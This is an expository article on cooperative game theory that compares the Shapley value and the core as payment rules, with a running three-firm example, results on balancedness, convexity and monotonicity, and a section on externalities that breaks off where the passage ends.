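# The Shapley value and the core as payment rules for holding a coalition together

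## Coalitions, worths and the two payment rules

The Shapley value and the core are two rules for dividing what a group earns by acting together. Both come from cooperative game theory, the branch of game theory that treats groups of players, rather than single players, as the units that act. The Shapley value pays each member the average of what it adds to the groups it could join. The core is the set of all divisions under which no member or group of members would earn more by leaving. The rules matter wherever parties could separate but have something to gain by staying together. The textbook chapter *The Core* mentions shared infrastructure and joint logistics, where a firm or municipality that dislikes its share can leave.

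Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. Donald Gillies introduced the core in a Princeton thesis the same year, but Francis Edgeworth had described such stable divisions in 1881 under the name "final settlements" (Serrano, *Cooperative Games*, 2007).

### Games and worths

A cooperative game has a finite set N of players, who may be persons, firms or countries. Any group of players is a coalition, and all of them together form the grand coalition N. In a game with transferable payoffs, every coalition S has a worth v(S), the total payoff that S can obtain for its members, who may share it however they like. The list of worths fully describes the game. It leaves out who makes offers to whom, in what order, and with what information. Serrano's reason for omitting these details is that predictions from detailed bargaining models can change a great deal when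 the details change.

An allocation x divides v(N) among the players. Player i receives x<sub>i</sub>, and x(S) is the sum that the members of S receive. Both rules require efficiency, x(N) = v(N), so the group pays out exactly what it earns. The term "efficiency" fits best when the game is superadditive, meaning that two coalitions with no member in common are worth at least as much merged as apart: v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). Serrano points out that without superadditivity, some split of the players into separate groups might earn more in total than N does, in which case dividing v(N) would give the players less than they could have earned.

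A three-player game from Dehez and Pacini (2024), *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, illustrates both rules. Suppose the players are three firms and the worths are their earnings in millions. Alone, firm 1 earns 25, firm 2 earns 15 and firm 3 earns 20. Firms 1 and 2 together earn 40, firms 1 and 3 earn 69, and firms 2 and 3 earn 66. Dehez and Pacini leave the worth of the grand coalition open; here, all three firms together earn 94.

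Firms 1 and 2 gain nothing by working together, since their joint worth of 40 is the sum of their separate worths, 25 and 15. Each gains a lot by working with firm 3. The game is superadditive, and the three firms together earn 34 more than they would separately, so they must decide how to divide that surplus.

### The Shapley value

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the rise in the coalition's worth when the player joins. It depends on who is already in the coalition. Firm 1 adds 49 when it joins firm 3 alone, but only 28 when it joins firms 2 and 3.

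Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, deals with this dependence by lining the players up in random order, with all orders equally likely. Each player gets the expected rise in worth when it joins those ahead of it in the line. With three players there are six orders:

| Order of joining | Firm 1 adds | Firm 2 adds | Firm 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 25 | 15 | 54 |
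| 1, 3, 2 | 25 | 25 | 44 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 25 | 15 | 54 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 28 | 15 | 51 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 49 | 25 | 20 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 28 | 46 | 20 |
| Average | 30 | 23.5 | 40.5 |

Every row adds up to 94, so the averages do too. The Shapley value of this game is (30, 23.5, 40.5). For n players the general formula is

$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

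The bracketed term is player i's marginal contribution to S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can be ordered in |S|! ways, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

Shapley did not start from the averaging. He started from conditions that a reasonable payment rule should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them. In the usual modern list there are four:

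- Efficiency: the payments add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same payment.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the players are in two games at once, their payments in the combined game are the sums of their payments in the two.

(The 1953 paper has three axioms, because, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* sets out, a single condition covers both efficiency and the null player.)

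The uniqueness proof in Manea's (2017) lecture notes, *Cooperative Games*, is short enough to work through on the example. It uses games in which a fixed team T earns a sum a when all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Players outside T make no difference, so they are null players and the axioms give them zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they split a equally. Any game is a sum of such team games, so additivity fixes the payments in every game.

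The three firms' game is the sum of their solo earnings of 25, 15 and 20, a joint gain of 24 for firms 1 and 3, a joint gain of 31 for firms 2 and 3, and a correction of −21 for all three together. The correction is negative because firm 3 cannot get both pairwise gains in full. Splitting each joint term equally among its members gives firm 1 25 + 12 − 7 = 30, firm 2 15 + 15.5 − 7 = 23.5, and firm 3 20 + 12 + 15.5 − 7 = 40.5, as before.

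This argument depends most on additivity, which is also the axiom that is hardest to defend as a principle of fairness. Serrano treats it as a mathematical convenience. Manea objects that two games played together may produce behavior that neither produces alone. But Peyton Young proved in 1985 that deriving the Shapley value requires neither additivity nor the null-player axiom. The same rule follows from efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that a player's payment depend only on its own marginal contributions.

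Manea also proves that the Shapley value is the only efficient rule under which, for any two players, either player's withdrawal would change the other's payment by the same amount, provided that the remaining players apply the same rule again. If firm 1 withdrew, firm 3's payment would fall from 40.5 to 35.5, and if firm 3 withdrew, firm 1's would fall from 30 to 25, a loss of 5 in each case. Firms 1 and 2 compete for the same partner, so each would gain 7 if the other withdrew. This balance between individual players does not guarantee that everyone stays.

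### The core

Under the Shapley value, firm 1 receives 5 more than it would earn alone, firm 2 receives 8.5 more and firm 3 receives 20.5 more, so no firm has a reason to leave on its own. But firms 2 and 3 receive 64 between them, and they could earn 66 as a pair. If they left together and split the 66 so that firm 2 got 24.5 and firm 3 got 41.5, each would be better off by 1.

The core rules this out. An allocation is in the core if it is efficient and

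x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

If a coalition S receives less than its worth v(S), it blocks the allocation, because its members can break away and divide v(S) so that each of them gains. No coalition blocks the allocation (27, 23, 44).

| Coalition | Worth | Shapley value pays | (27, 23, 44) pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| 2 | 15 | 23.5 | 23 |
| 3 | 20 | 40.5 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 40 | 53.5 | 50 |
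| 1 and 3 | 69 | 70.5 | 71 |
| 2 and 3 | 66 | **64** | 67 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 94 | 94 | 94 |

For a coalition to be stable, every group of members must receive at least what it would have if it left together. Call that amount the group's retained payoff. Guaranteeing each member only their own retained payoff is far too weak, because a group's retained payoff is usually more than the sum of its members' retained payoffs. For example, the allocation (59, 15, 20) gives firm 1 the entire gain of 34 and gives firms 2 and 3 exactly their solo earnings. No firm would do better by leaving alone, but firms 2 and 3 share 35 when they could have 66 by leaving together. Covering every group makes the list of conditions longer. Three players form seven coalitions, ten form 1,023, and twenty form more than a million.

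### A ceiling on every core payment

The core inequalities look like floors. They also imply a ceiling. In a core allocation the players other than i must together receive at least v(N without i), the worth of the grand coalition minus that player. The total is v(N), so what remains for player i is at most

x<sub>i</sub> ≤ v(N) − v(N without i).

The right-hand side is player i's marginal contribution to the grand coalition, which is the amount the coalition's worth would fall if i left. No player receives more than this in a core allocation. If one did, the other players would be better off without that player.

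The ceilings for the three firms are 94 − 66 = 28, 94 − 69 = 25 and 94 − 40 = 54, which add up to 107. Paying every firm its full marginal contribution to the grand coalition would overspend by 13, because some of the joint gain of 34 depends on several firms at once and so counts toward each one's contribution. The firms cannot all receive their ceilings, so the payment rule must determine which firms get less and by how much.

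With three players in a superadditive game, only the ceilings and the solo earnings limit the core. Here the core is every allocation that pays firm 1 between 25 and 28, firm 2 between 15 and 25, and firm 3 the rest, which is between 41 and 54. In larger games, coalitions of intermediate size can shrink the core further. Gong, Dietzenbacher and Peters (2021), in *Two-bound core games and the nucleolus*, study the games in which one lower and one upper bound per player still describe the core completely.

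The Shapley value misses the core because firm 1 gets 30, above its ceiling of 28. Firms 2 and 3 earn 66 as a pair and firm 1 earns 25 alone, which makes 91, so bringing firm 1 in adds just 3 to the total. The Shapley value raises firm 1's pay by 5. The excess comes from the fifth row of the table of orders, where firm 1 joins firm 3 before firm 2 has arrived and adds 49. That number is a true fact about the game, and it counts for a sixth of firm 1's average, but by the time all three firms are at the table firm 3 already has another partner. (Dehez and Pacini calculate that the conflict vanishes once the grand coalition is worth 97 or more.)

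In a second example from *The Core*, three players divide 1,000 coins, and the Shapley value is (350, 450, 200). The first two players together receive 800 but could get 900 on their own. The third receives 200, although its presence adds only 100.

The ceiling is not necessarily a fair limit. One of Shapley's examples from 1967 is a market in which a left and a right glove together sell for a dollar and single gloves are worthless. Suppose one player owns a left glove and two players own a right glove each. Either owner of a right glove can leave without reducing the total, so both have a ceiling of zero, and the only allocation in the core gives the whole dollar to the owner of the left glove. The Shapley value gives that owner two thirds of the dollar and each of the others one sixth. Shapley defended this more generous division on the grounds that sellers on the crowded side of the market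 have some bargaining power, since they could agree to hold gloves back and raise their price. This is a reasonable point about collusion, but the owner of the left glove and one of the others can still object that they receive only five sixths of a dollar between them, when they could leave and earn a whole dollar together.

### One allocation or a set of them

Serrano presents the core as a prediction of which divisions can survive when players are free to regroup, and the Shapley value as a norm under which those who contribute more are paid more. He acknowledges that this is a simplification, and other authors treat the core as a norm and the Shapley value as a prediction.

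The Shapley value gives exactly one allocation for every game with transferable payoffs, while the core is a set that may contain many allocations or none. For example, when two players can split a dollar that neither can get alone, the core contains every possible split, including those that give one player the whole dollar. The Shapley value gives each player fifty cents.

Serrano's parliament of 100 seats, where 51 votes secure a prize of 1, shows the opposite extreme. If one party has 90 seats and five parties have 2 each, both rules give everything to the large party. If the large party instead has 35 seats and the other five have 13 each, the Shapley value gives one third to the large party and two fifteenths to each small one, but the core is empty. Whichever party stays away, the rest still have a majority, so all six ceilings are zero and no core allocation could distribute the prize.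 Under any split, including the Shapley split, some majority can do better. The Shapley value always gives an answer, which is convenient for an accountant or an arbitrator, but that answer is not evidence that the coalition will hold. Theorems from the 1960s and later give the exact condition for a nonempty core and the conditions under which the Shapley value lies inside it.

### What both rules presuppose

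*A value for n-person games* lists assumptions that Shapley took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, and the core as defined here relies on them too. One is that utility is transferable, which means that players can pass money, or something that works like money, to each other at a rate of one to one. Suppose the customers of the three firms pay mostly firm 3. Then (27, 23, 44) requires firm 3 to pass on most of what it collects. Breakaway groups need side payments too. If firms 2 and 3 left and split their 66 by the Shapley value of the two-firm game, firm 3 would get 35.5 and regret leaving. The threat to leave works only because firm 2 can give up part of its share to persuade firm 3 to join it.

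Both rules also assume that agreements are binding. The encyclopedia entry *Cooperative Games* (2017) makes binding agreements part of the definition of a cooperative game. In the grand coalition, a contract, a court or a treaty body must ensure that each firm does the work on which the 94 depends and that the side payments are made. A group that leaves also needs enforcement, because firms 2 and 3 can count on 66 only if each can hold the other to its part. Neither payment rule provides this enforcement. A core allocation removes the incentive to leave for a better deal, but it doesn't prevent a member from staying, collecting its share and shirking.

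The remaining assumption is about the worths. In his 1967 paper, Shapley defines v(S) as what a coalition S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do, and he warns that this figure is too pessimistic if the others could hold S down only by seriously harming themselves. If firms' earnings do not depend on one another's conduct, the retained payoff of S is v(S). But if firm 1 can affect the sales of the other two, their 66 depends on what firm 1 does after they leave, so computing the core requires an assumption about firm 1's response.

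## What the theorems prove when outsiders do not matter

When a group's earnings after leaving depend only on its own members, theorems establish which games have a core allocation and which of those games have their Shapley value in the core.

### When a core allocation exists

Suppose any two of three players can win a prize of 1, and all three together also win 1. A core allocation would have to pay every pair at least 1. Each player belongs to two of the three pairs, so adding the three requirements counts every payment twice, and the payments would have to total at least 1.5. The players have only 1 to divide, so the core of this majority game is empty.

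Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 proved independently that an argument of this kind exists for every game with an empty core. Give each coalition S a weight λ(S) between 0 and 1 so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Weights with this property are balanced, and a game is balanced if

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}\lambda(S)\,v(S)\le v(N)$$

for every choice of balanced weights. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that the core is nonempty exactly when the game is balanced.

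Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London interpret the weights as time. Each player has one unit of time to divide among the coalitions it belongs to. A coalition S that runs for a fraction λ(S) of the time earns that fraction of its worth. In the majority game, each player can spend half its time with each of the other two, so each pair runs half the time and the three pairs together earn 1.5. In a balanced game, no such part-time schedule earns more than the grand coalition working full time.

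Half of the proof takes one line. If x is in the core, then for any balanced weights

$$\sum_{S}\lambda(S)\,v(S)\le\sum_{S}\lambda(S)\,x(S)=x(N)=v(N),$$

because each player's payment enters the middle sum with a total weight of 1.

The other half uses linear programming. A paymaster who wants to spend as little as possible while paying every coalition at least its worth minimises x(N) subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for all S. Since N is itself a coalition, the total payment must be at least v(N), and the core is nonempty exactly when the smallest possible total equals v(N). Every linear program has a dual, and the two have the same optimal value whenever both have feasible solutions, as they do here. The dual of the paymaster's problem is to choose balanced weights that maximise Σλ(S)v(S), which means finding the most profitable part-time schedule. The smallest total payment therefore equals the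 most that any schedule can earn, and it equals v(N) exactly when no schedule earns more than v(N).

There are infinitely many balanced weights, but it is enough to check a finite list of schedules, because every other schedule is a mixture of those. The coalitions used in one schedule on the list form a minimal balanced collection. With three players there are five, and for the three firms of the running example they require v(N) to be at least

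- 25 + 15 + 20 = 60, if each firm works alone;
- 40 + 20 = 60, 69 + 15 = 84 and 66 + 25 = 91, if two firms work together and the third works alone;
- (40 + 69 + 66)/2 = 87.5, if every pair runs half the time.

The binding requirement is 91. Since the firms earn 94 together, their core is nonempty, with 3 to spare.

The list grows quickly with the number of players. *Core Stability of the Shapley Value for Cooperative Games* (Abe and Nakada, 2021) tabulates nine types for four players, or 41 collections if relabellings of the players are counted separately. Nobody has an explicit description of the list for an arbitrary number of players, but in 1965 Bezalel Peleg published an algorithm that generates it.

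Adding or removing one member can empty the core. In an example from the Queen Mary notes, an expedition finds treasure, and each piece takes two people to carry home. If the expedition has four or more members and the number is even, the only core allocation gives each member the value of half a piece. If the number is odd, the core is empty. With 101 members, the group can carry 50 pieces, but if each member could divide their time equally among all the others, the pairs would be worth 50.5 pieces in total. One person is always left without a partner and can undercut someone who has one.

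### Fines, subsidies and the nucleolus

Hannes Strass's 2026 lecture slides describe three hospitals that can share X-ray machines. One hospital alone gains nothing, any two gain 5, and all three gain 6. Running every pair half the time would yield 7.5, which is more than 6, so the core is empty even though the third hospital adds 1.

One remedy is to fine any group that leaves. If the fine is ε, an allocation is stable as long as x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition other than N. The least core is the set of allocations that are stable under the smallest fine that makes any allocation stable. For the hospitals, the three pairs' requirements add up to 15 − 3ε. Each hospital belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' payments add up to 12, and the smallest sufficient fine is 1. Under that fine, the only stable allocation is an equal split of 2 each.

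The other remedy is an outside subsidy, paid only if everyone stays. The smallest subsidy that works is the gap between the value of the best part-time schedule and v(N), which is 1.5 for the hospitals and half a piece of treasure for an expedition with an odd number of members, however large. The hospital subsidy is poor value because the sponsor spends 1.5 to secure a third member who raises the total by 1. It makes sense only if the sponsor has another reason to want full participation. A fine costs nothing as long as nobody leaves, but somebody must be able to collect it from a group that has already left.

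Ordinary costs of separation work like a fine for leaving. Under the Shapley value, firms 2 and 3 together receive 64, but they could earn 66 as a pair. If splitting off would cost them more than 2 in legal fees and duplicated equipment, they have no reason to do it. A payment rule that falls outside the core may therefore still hold a coalition together in practice if the shortfall is small enough.

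The least core can still contain many allocations, and David Schmeidler's nucleolus, from 1969, selects one of them. The excess of a coalition S is v(S) − x(S), the amount it would gain by leaving. The nucleolus is the allocation that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. A game has exactly one nucleolus if some allocation pays every player at least their solo worth, and the nucleolus lies in the core whenever the core is nonempty.

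For the three firms at v(N) = 94, the tightest conflict is between firm 1 and the pair of firms 2 and 3. Separately, the two sides could earn 25 + 66 = 91, which leaves 3 to share. An even split gives 26.5 to firm 1 and 67.5 to the pair. The next tightest conflict is between firm 2, which could earn 15 alone, and firms 1 and 3, which could earn 69 together. That leaves 10 to share, so firm 2 gets 15 + 5 = 20. Firm 3 gets the remaining 47.5. Compared with the Shapley value, firms 1 and 2 each get 3.5 less and firm 3 gets 7 more.

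### Convex games

A game is convex if a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition they join grows. An equivalent condition is v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T. Shapley proved in 1971 that every convex game has a nonempty core that contains the Shapley value.

If the players arrive one at a time, in any order, and each is paid the value it adds on arrival, the payments total v(N). If only the members of a coalition S arrived, in the same order, the value they added would total v(S). When everyone arrives, each member of S finds the same members of S already there, and possibly other players too, so by convexity it adds at least as much. The payments to S therefore total at least v(S). This holds for every coalition and every order, so the payments are always in the core.

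The Shapley value is the average of the payments over all orders. If several allocations each pay S at least v(S), their average does too, so the Shapley value is also in the core.

Strass's slides include a convex game in which players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 on their own, the pairs earn 4 (players 1 and 2), 5 (players 1 and 3) and 6 (players 2 and 3), and all three together earn 8. The six orders in which the players can join produce three different allocations, (1, 3, 4), (2, 2, 4) and (2, 3, 3), each of them twice. All three are in the core, and so is their average, the Shapley value (5/3, 8/3, 11/3).

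Convexity is also necessary for *every* order of joining to produce payments in the core. Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, cite Shapley and Tatsuro Ichiishi's result that a game is convex if and only if its core consists of all the weighted averages of the order-of-joining payments. For the three firms at 94, the order 3, 1, 2 produces payments outside the core, with 49 for firm 1 and 45 for firms 2 and 3 together.

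Convexity means that members complement each other, so a newcomer adds at least as much to a group as to any smaller group within it. It fails when two members can substitute for each other. Firms 1 and 2 both need firm 3 as a partner, and each adds less to firm 3 once the other has joined. Firm 1 adds 49 to firm 3 alone, so for convexity to hold it would have to add at least 49 to firms 2 and 3 together, which requires v(N) to be at least 115.

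### Weaker conditions and an exact one

The Shapley value is an average, so it should be enough for contributions to rise on average. Elena Iñarra and José Usategui worked this idea out in 1993. As Izawa and Takahashi (1998), in *n 人ゲームの Shapley 値について* ("On the Shapley value of n-person games"), state the definition, a game is average convex if, for any two coalitions A and B with no member in common,

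$$\sum_{i\in B}\bigl[v(A\cup B)-v((A\cup B)\setminus\{i\})\bigr]\;\ge\;\sum_{i\in B}\bigl[v(B)-v(B\setminus\{i\})\bigr].$$

Iñarra and Usategui proved that the Shapley value is in the core if the marginal contributions of any coalition's existing members do not fall in total when others join. An individual member's contribution may still fall.

In the pair of firms 2 and 3, firm 2's marginal contribution is 46 and firm 3's is 51, for a total of 97. In the grand coalition, their marginal contributions are v(N) − 69 and v(N) − 40, which add up to at least 97 if v(N) is at least 103. This is the strictest of the requirements for average convexity in this game.

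The Shapley value can be in the core even below 103. Dehez and Pacini proved that in a superadditive three-player game, the Shapley value is in the core exactly when each player's marginal contribution to the grand coalition is at least the average of what the player earns alone and what it adds, on average, as the second to join. This is because a core payment cannot exceed what the player adds as the last to join. The Shapley value pays each player the average of that contribution and the other two amounts, which is within the limit exactly when the other two amounts average no more than the limit.

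For the three firms, everything depends on firm 1. It earns 25 alone. As the second to join it adds 25 to firm 2 or 49 to firm 3, an average of 37. Its contribution as the last to join is v(N) − 66. As v(N) rises, the game passes four thresholds:

| Property of the game | Firm 1 must add, joining last, at least | v(N) at least |
|---|---|---|
| The core is nonempty | 25, its solo earnings | 91 |
| The Shapley value is in the core | 31, the average of 25 and 37 | 97 |
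| The game is average convex | 37, its average contribution as second to join | 103 |
| The game is convex | 49, its largest contribution as second to join | 115 |

When the three firms together earn 97, the Shapley value is (31, 24.5, 41.5), and firms 2 and 3 receive exactly the 66 that they could earn by leaving. When the total is between 91 and 97, stable divisions exist, but the Shapley value is not one of them. The firms' total of 94 is in this range.

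Izawa and Takahashi give an example in which the Shapley value is in the core although the game is not average convex. Nobody earns anything alone, players 1 and 2 earn 5 together, each of the other pairs earns 7, and all three earn 10. The Shapley value is (3, 3, 4), which gives exactly 7 to each of the two pairs that earn 7.

For any number of players, Izawa and Takahashi proved that the Shapley value is in the core if and only if, for every coalition T,

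$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}\sum_{i\in S\cap T}\Bigl[v^{i}(S)-v^{i}(S\cap T)\Bigr]\ge 0,$$

where s is the size of S and v<sup>i</sup>(S) = v(S) − v(S without i). To read this formula, picture the random line of arrivals again. When player i from T arrives, S is the group made up of i and everyone ahead of it. The first term in the brackets is what i adds to all of them, and the second is what i would add if only the members of T counted. Summed over all the orders, the first terms give the Shapley payments to T and the second terms give v(T).

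So the condition is the core inequality for T in another form, and checking it takes as much work as computing the Shapley value and testing every coalition. But it shows that stability requires the members of any group to be, on average, at least as productive when they work with players outside the group as when they work only with each other.

The Shapley value can lie outside the core even in an exact game, where every coalition has some core allocation that pays it exactly its worth. William Lucas asked in 1978 whether the Shapley value of an exact game is always in the core, and M. A. Rabie answered in 1981 with a five-player counterexample.

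Abe and Nakada find the general conditions too complex to yield much insight, and offer a way to build every game whose Shapley value is in the core. They start with a game in which each coalition is worth the sum of its members' Shapley payments. Then they subtract from the worths of coalitions smaller than N in fixed patterns, one for each minimal balanced collection, that leave the Shapley value unchanged. The Shapley value is in the core exactly when none of the subtractions needed to reach the actual game is negative.

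For the three firms at v(N) = 97, the construction starts from payments of 31, 24.5 and 41.5 and reaches the actual worths through three patterns of subtraction. The first subtracts 6 from each firm's solo worth. The second subtracts 3.5 from firm 2 alone and 3.5 from the pair of firms 1 and 3. The third subtracts 15.5 from firm 3 alone and 15.5 from the pair of firms 1 and 2. No pattern subtracts anything from the pair of firms 2 and 3, so that pair has no slack, meaning its combined payment equals its worth.

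If the Shapley value is in the core of each of two games with the same players, it is also in the core of their sum, because both the payments and the coalitions' worths add. Separate ventures that are each stable under the Shapley value therefore stay stable when their accounts are merged, as long as the merger doesn't create new gains for some subgroup.

### How demanding the conditions are with three players

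Dehez and Pacini also calculated how often the conditions hold. They first put all three-player games on the same scale by subtracting the players' solo earnings and dividing by the total gain from cooperation. Every solo worth becomes 0 and v(N) becomes 1. The players can be numbered so that the pairs' worths satisfy a ≤ b ≤ c, where a belongs to players 1 and 2, b to players 1 and 3, and c to players 2 and 3. For a superadditive game all three numbers are between 0 and 1, and the conditions become short:

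- The core is nonempty if a + b + c ≤ 2.
- The game is convex if b + c ≤ 1.
- The Shapley value is in the core if c ≤ 1 − (a + b)/4.

The last line follows from comparing player 1's Shapley value, (a + b)/6 + (1 − c)/3, with its ceiling, 1 − c. Only player 1 needs checking, because the other two players form the most productive pair. If that pair cannot earn more on its own than the Shapley value pays it, no other pair can.

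If all values of a, b and c are equally likely, the share of games with a property is a ratio of volumes. Fix a and look at the possible points (b, c) in the plane. The points at which the Shapley value is in the core form a triangle with area (2 − 3a)²/10, for a between 0 and 2/3. The convex games form a triangle with area (1/2 − a)², for a up to 1/2. The area for all balanced games is 1/2 − a + a²/4 when a is at most 1/2, and (2 − 3a)²/4 from there to 2/3. Integrating over a gives the volumes:

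| Three-player superadditive games | Volume | Share of balanced games |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5/36 | 100% |
| Shapley value in the core | 4/45 | 64% |
| Convex | 1/24 | 30% |

The exact figure of 64% agrees with Toshitaka Fukiharu's 2013 simulations, which gave a range of 60% to 65%. Superadditive games have a total volume of 1/6, so five sixths of them have a nonempty core, a little over half have a core that contains the Shapley value, and a quarter are convex.

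These percentages depend on the uniform draw, and we have no reason to think that real joint ventures are spread evenly over the values of a, b and c. They also cover only three players. Still, convexity is far stricter than necessary, because more than half of the games in which the Shapley value is stable are not convex.

The inequality is more useful than the percentages. In a balanced three-player game, the Shapley value is always in the core if no pair can produce more than two thirds of the total gain. It can fall outside the core when the best pair earns nearly as much as all three players together and the third player would still be a good partner for either of them separately. For example, firms 2 and 3 can produce 31 of the total gain of 34 (91%) without firm 1, and firms 1 and 3 could still produce 24 together.

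### The price of being replaceable

The glove market from Shapley's 1967 paper supports the opposite complaint, that the core is too extreme. When one player has a left glove and two others each have a right glove, the core pays the left-glove owner the full value of a pair, 1, and the others nothing. The Shapley value pays the left-glove owner 2/3 and each of the others 1/6.

The two rules respond very differently to competition. Suppose that one player owns a left glove, m players own a right glove each, and a pair is worth a dollar. If the players arrive in random order, the owner of the left glove completes a pair unless they arrive first. The Shapley value therefore pays that owner m/(m + 1) of the dollar, which is half when m is 1, two thirds when m is 2, and 99 cents when m is 99. The core allows any split when m is 1 but gives the owner of the left glove the whole dollar when m is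 2 or more. The rules nearly agree when many players own right gloves. They disagree most when m is 2, and the core's payment then depends entirely on whether the second owner of a right glove is really a substitute for the first.

Paying the right-glove owners nothing satisfies the core inequalities, but only just, because each owner gets nothing whether they stay or leave. If both leave, the left glove is worthless. Anyone who had expected these payments would also have had no reason to acquire a right glove. The Shapley value avoids these problems by paying the right-glove owners something, and a fine of one sixth of a dollar for leaving would be enough to make it stable.

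### Rewarding members who make the coalition better

So far the worths have been fixed, but members can often raise them through investment or better methods, and their pay affects whether they do. *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985) studies what happens when one coalition's worth rises and all others stay the same. A payment rule is coalitionally monotonic if no member of that coalition then receives less. The Shapley value has this property because the increase raises each member's marginal contribution to that coalition and leaves their other marginal contributions unchanged.

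Young proved that with five or more players, no rule that always selects a core allocation when one exists can be coalitionally monotonic. Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extended the result to four players and showed that with three players, infinitely many core rules are monotonic.

A four-player example in *Monotonic core solutions* (Arin, 2010) makes the proof easy to follow. It amounts to a market in which players 1 and 2 each own a left glove, players 3 and 4 each own a right glove, and a matching pair sells for 12. All four players together earn 24, and any three earn 12. Now suppose that players 2, 3 and 4 discover how to earn 24 without player 1. A core allocation can then pay player 1 at most zero. Since player 3 can still earn 12 with player 1, a core allocation must pay player 3 at least 12, and likewise player 4. Those payments use up the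 24, so player 2 gets nothing.

Player 2 belongs to the group that improved, so a monotonic core rule cannot have paid player 2 anything before the discovery either. The same argument applies to each of players 1, 3 and 4 if a different group of three makes the discovery. The rule would therefore have had to pay all four players zero in the original game, which is impossible because it had to pay out 24.

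This is a bad outcome for player 2, because the discovery it helped make left player 1 redundant. Player 1 will now work with player 3 or player 4 for next to nothing, and player 2 also owns a left glove, so it has to match that price. If player 2 foresees this, it should keep the idea to itself. Under the Shapley value, everyone receives 6 before the discovery. Afterwards, players 2, 3 and 4 receive 7 each and player 1 receives 3. The inventors gain, but players 1 and 3 now receive 10 between them and could leave and earn 12.

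For any one of the four discoveries, a core rule could have avoided the problem. For example, players 2, 3 and 4 would have lost nothing by their discovery if the rule had from the start been paying (0, 0, 12, 12), which is in the original core. But the rule must choose an allocation before anyone knows which group will improve. Arin concludes that no core rule can meet even the much weaker demand of protecting improving players whenever the cores before and after that one improvement contain a pair of allocations that would do so.

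The problem also arises in games with fairly large cores. Izquierdo and Rafels use a family of such games to prove the four-player result, and they extend it to rules that select a set of core allocations instead of one. The nucleolus and the least core both violate monotonicity. They quote the game theorist Michael Maschler, who concluded from the original theorem that anyone who considers monotonicity essential because it provides incentives must sometimes discard the core.

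Another of their examples shows that when two players both contribute more, one of them may have to be paid less. Three players put 1, 2 and 3 units of an input into joint production. A group with fewer than 5 units produces 1 unit of output per unit of input, and a group with 5 or more produces 1.5. All three players together produce 9, and (1, 5, 3) is in the core. Then players 1 and 2 each contribute one unit more. Total output rises to 12, but players 1 and 3 now have 5 units between them and can produce 7.5 on their own, up from 4. Player 2 can therefore receive at most 4.5 in the core, less than the 5 it received before.

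Izquierdo and Rafels prove that this cannot happen if only one player raises its input in a production process of this kind, with an average product that never falls. Some new core allocation then always pays that player more than before. In the example, the Shapley value raises player 1's pay from about 1.2 to 3.2 and player 2's from about 3.4 to 4.4. It was in the core before the two contributions but is not afterwards, because it pays players 2 and 3 about 8.8 together, and they could produce 9 without player 1.

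A weaker requirement, aggregate monotonicity, is that nobody should lose when v(N) rises and every other worth stays the same. Core rules can satisfy it. Nimrod Megiddo showed with a nine-player game in 1974 that the nucleolus does not, but Arin points out that the per capita nucleolus does. This variant divides each coalition's excess by its number of members before comparing excesses. It can still cut a player's payment when the worth of a smaller coalition containing that player rises along with v(N). In a six-player game of Arin's, the worth of the grand coalition rises from 10 to 12 and the worth of a group of five rises from 4 to 8. Player 1 belongs to both and no coalition earns anything without it, yet its payment falls from 5 to about 4.1.

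Aggregate monotonicity requires that a larger total leave every member at least as well off. Tauman and Zapechelnyuk (2010), in *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, construct a four-player game to point out a class of economic situations in which this requirement is not appealing. Their objection weakens the case against the nucleolus, but it doesn't help player 2 in the glove market, whose own group made the improvement.

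In convex games, the Shapley value is both in the core and monotonic, so the two requirements do not conflict. For games in general, a rule that picks the Shapley value when it is in the core, and some other core allocation when it is not, is not even aggregate monotonic, as an example of Arin's shows. Suppose that player 1 and any two of three other players earn 4, all four players also earn 4, and every other coalition earns nothing. The group loses nothing if any one of the other three leaves, so the only core allocation is (4, 0, 0, 0). If v(N) then rises to 8, the game becomes convex, and the rule picks its Shapley value, (3, 5/3, 5/3, 5/3). Player 1's pay falls from 4 to 3 even though the total has doubled.

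## The gamma-core: what a member keeps if everyone else then acts alone

Every theorem so far assumes that a group's earnings depend only on its own members. This assumption fails when there are externalities, which are effects of one party's actions on the payoffs of others, as in pollution or competition for customers. In these cases, v(S) has no definite value until we specify what the players outside S will do.

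Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their total output. If they merge, they produce 6 units and earn 36. If each maximizes its own profit, each produces 4 units and earns 16. But either firm could instead produce 12 units, which would drive the price to zero and leave the other with nothing. A firm's retained payoff is therefore 16 if we assume the other firm would maximize its own profit, and 0 if we assume it would produce 12 units. Demand and costs don't determine which assumption is right. The firms can bargain over only 4 of the 36 if each retains 16, whereas every division is in the core if each retains 0, including one that gives a firm nothing.

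### Assuming the worst

The traditional answer, which Shapley used in 1967, is the alpha assumption that the outsiders choose whatever hurts S most, so v(S) is the most that S can guarantee itself.

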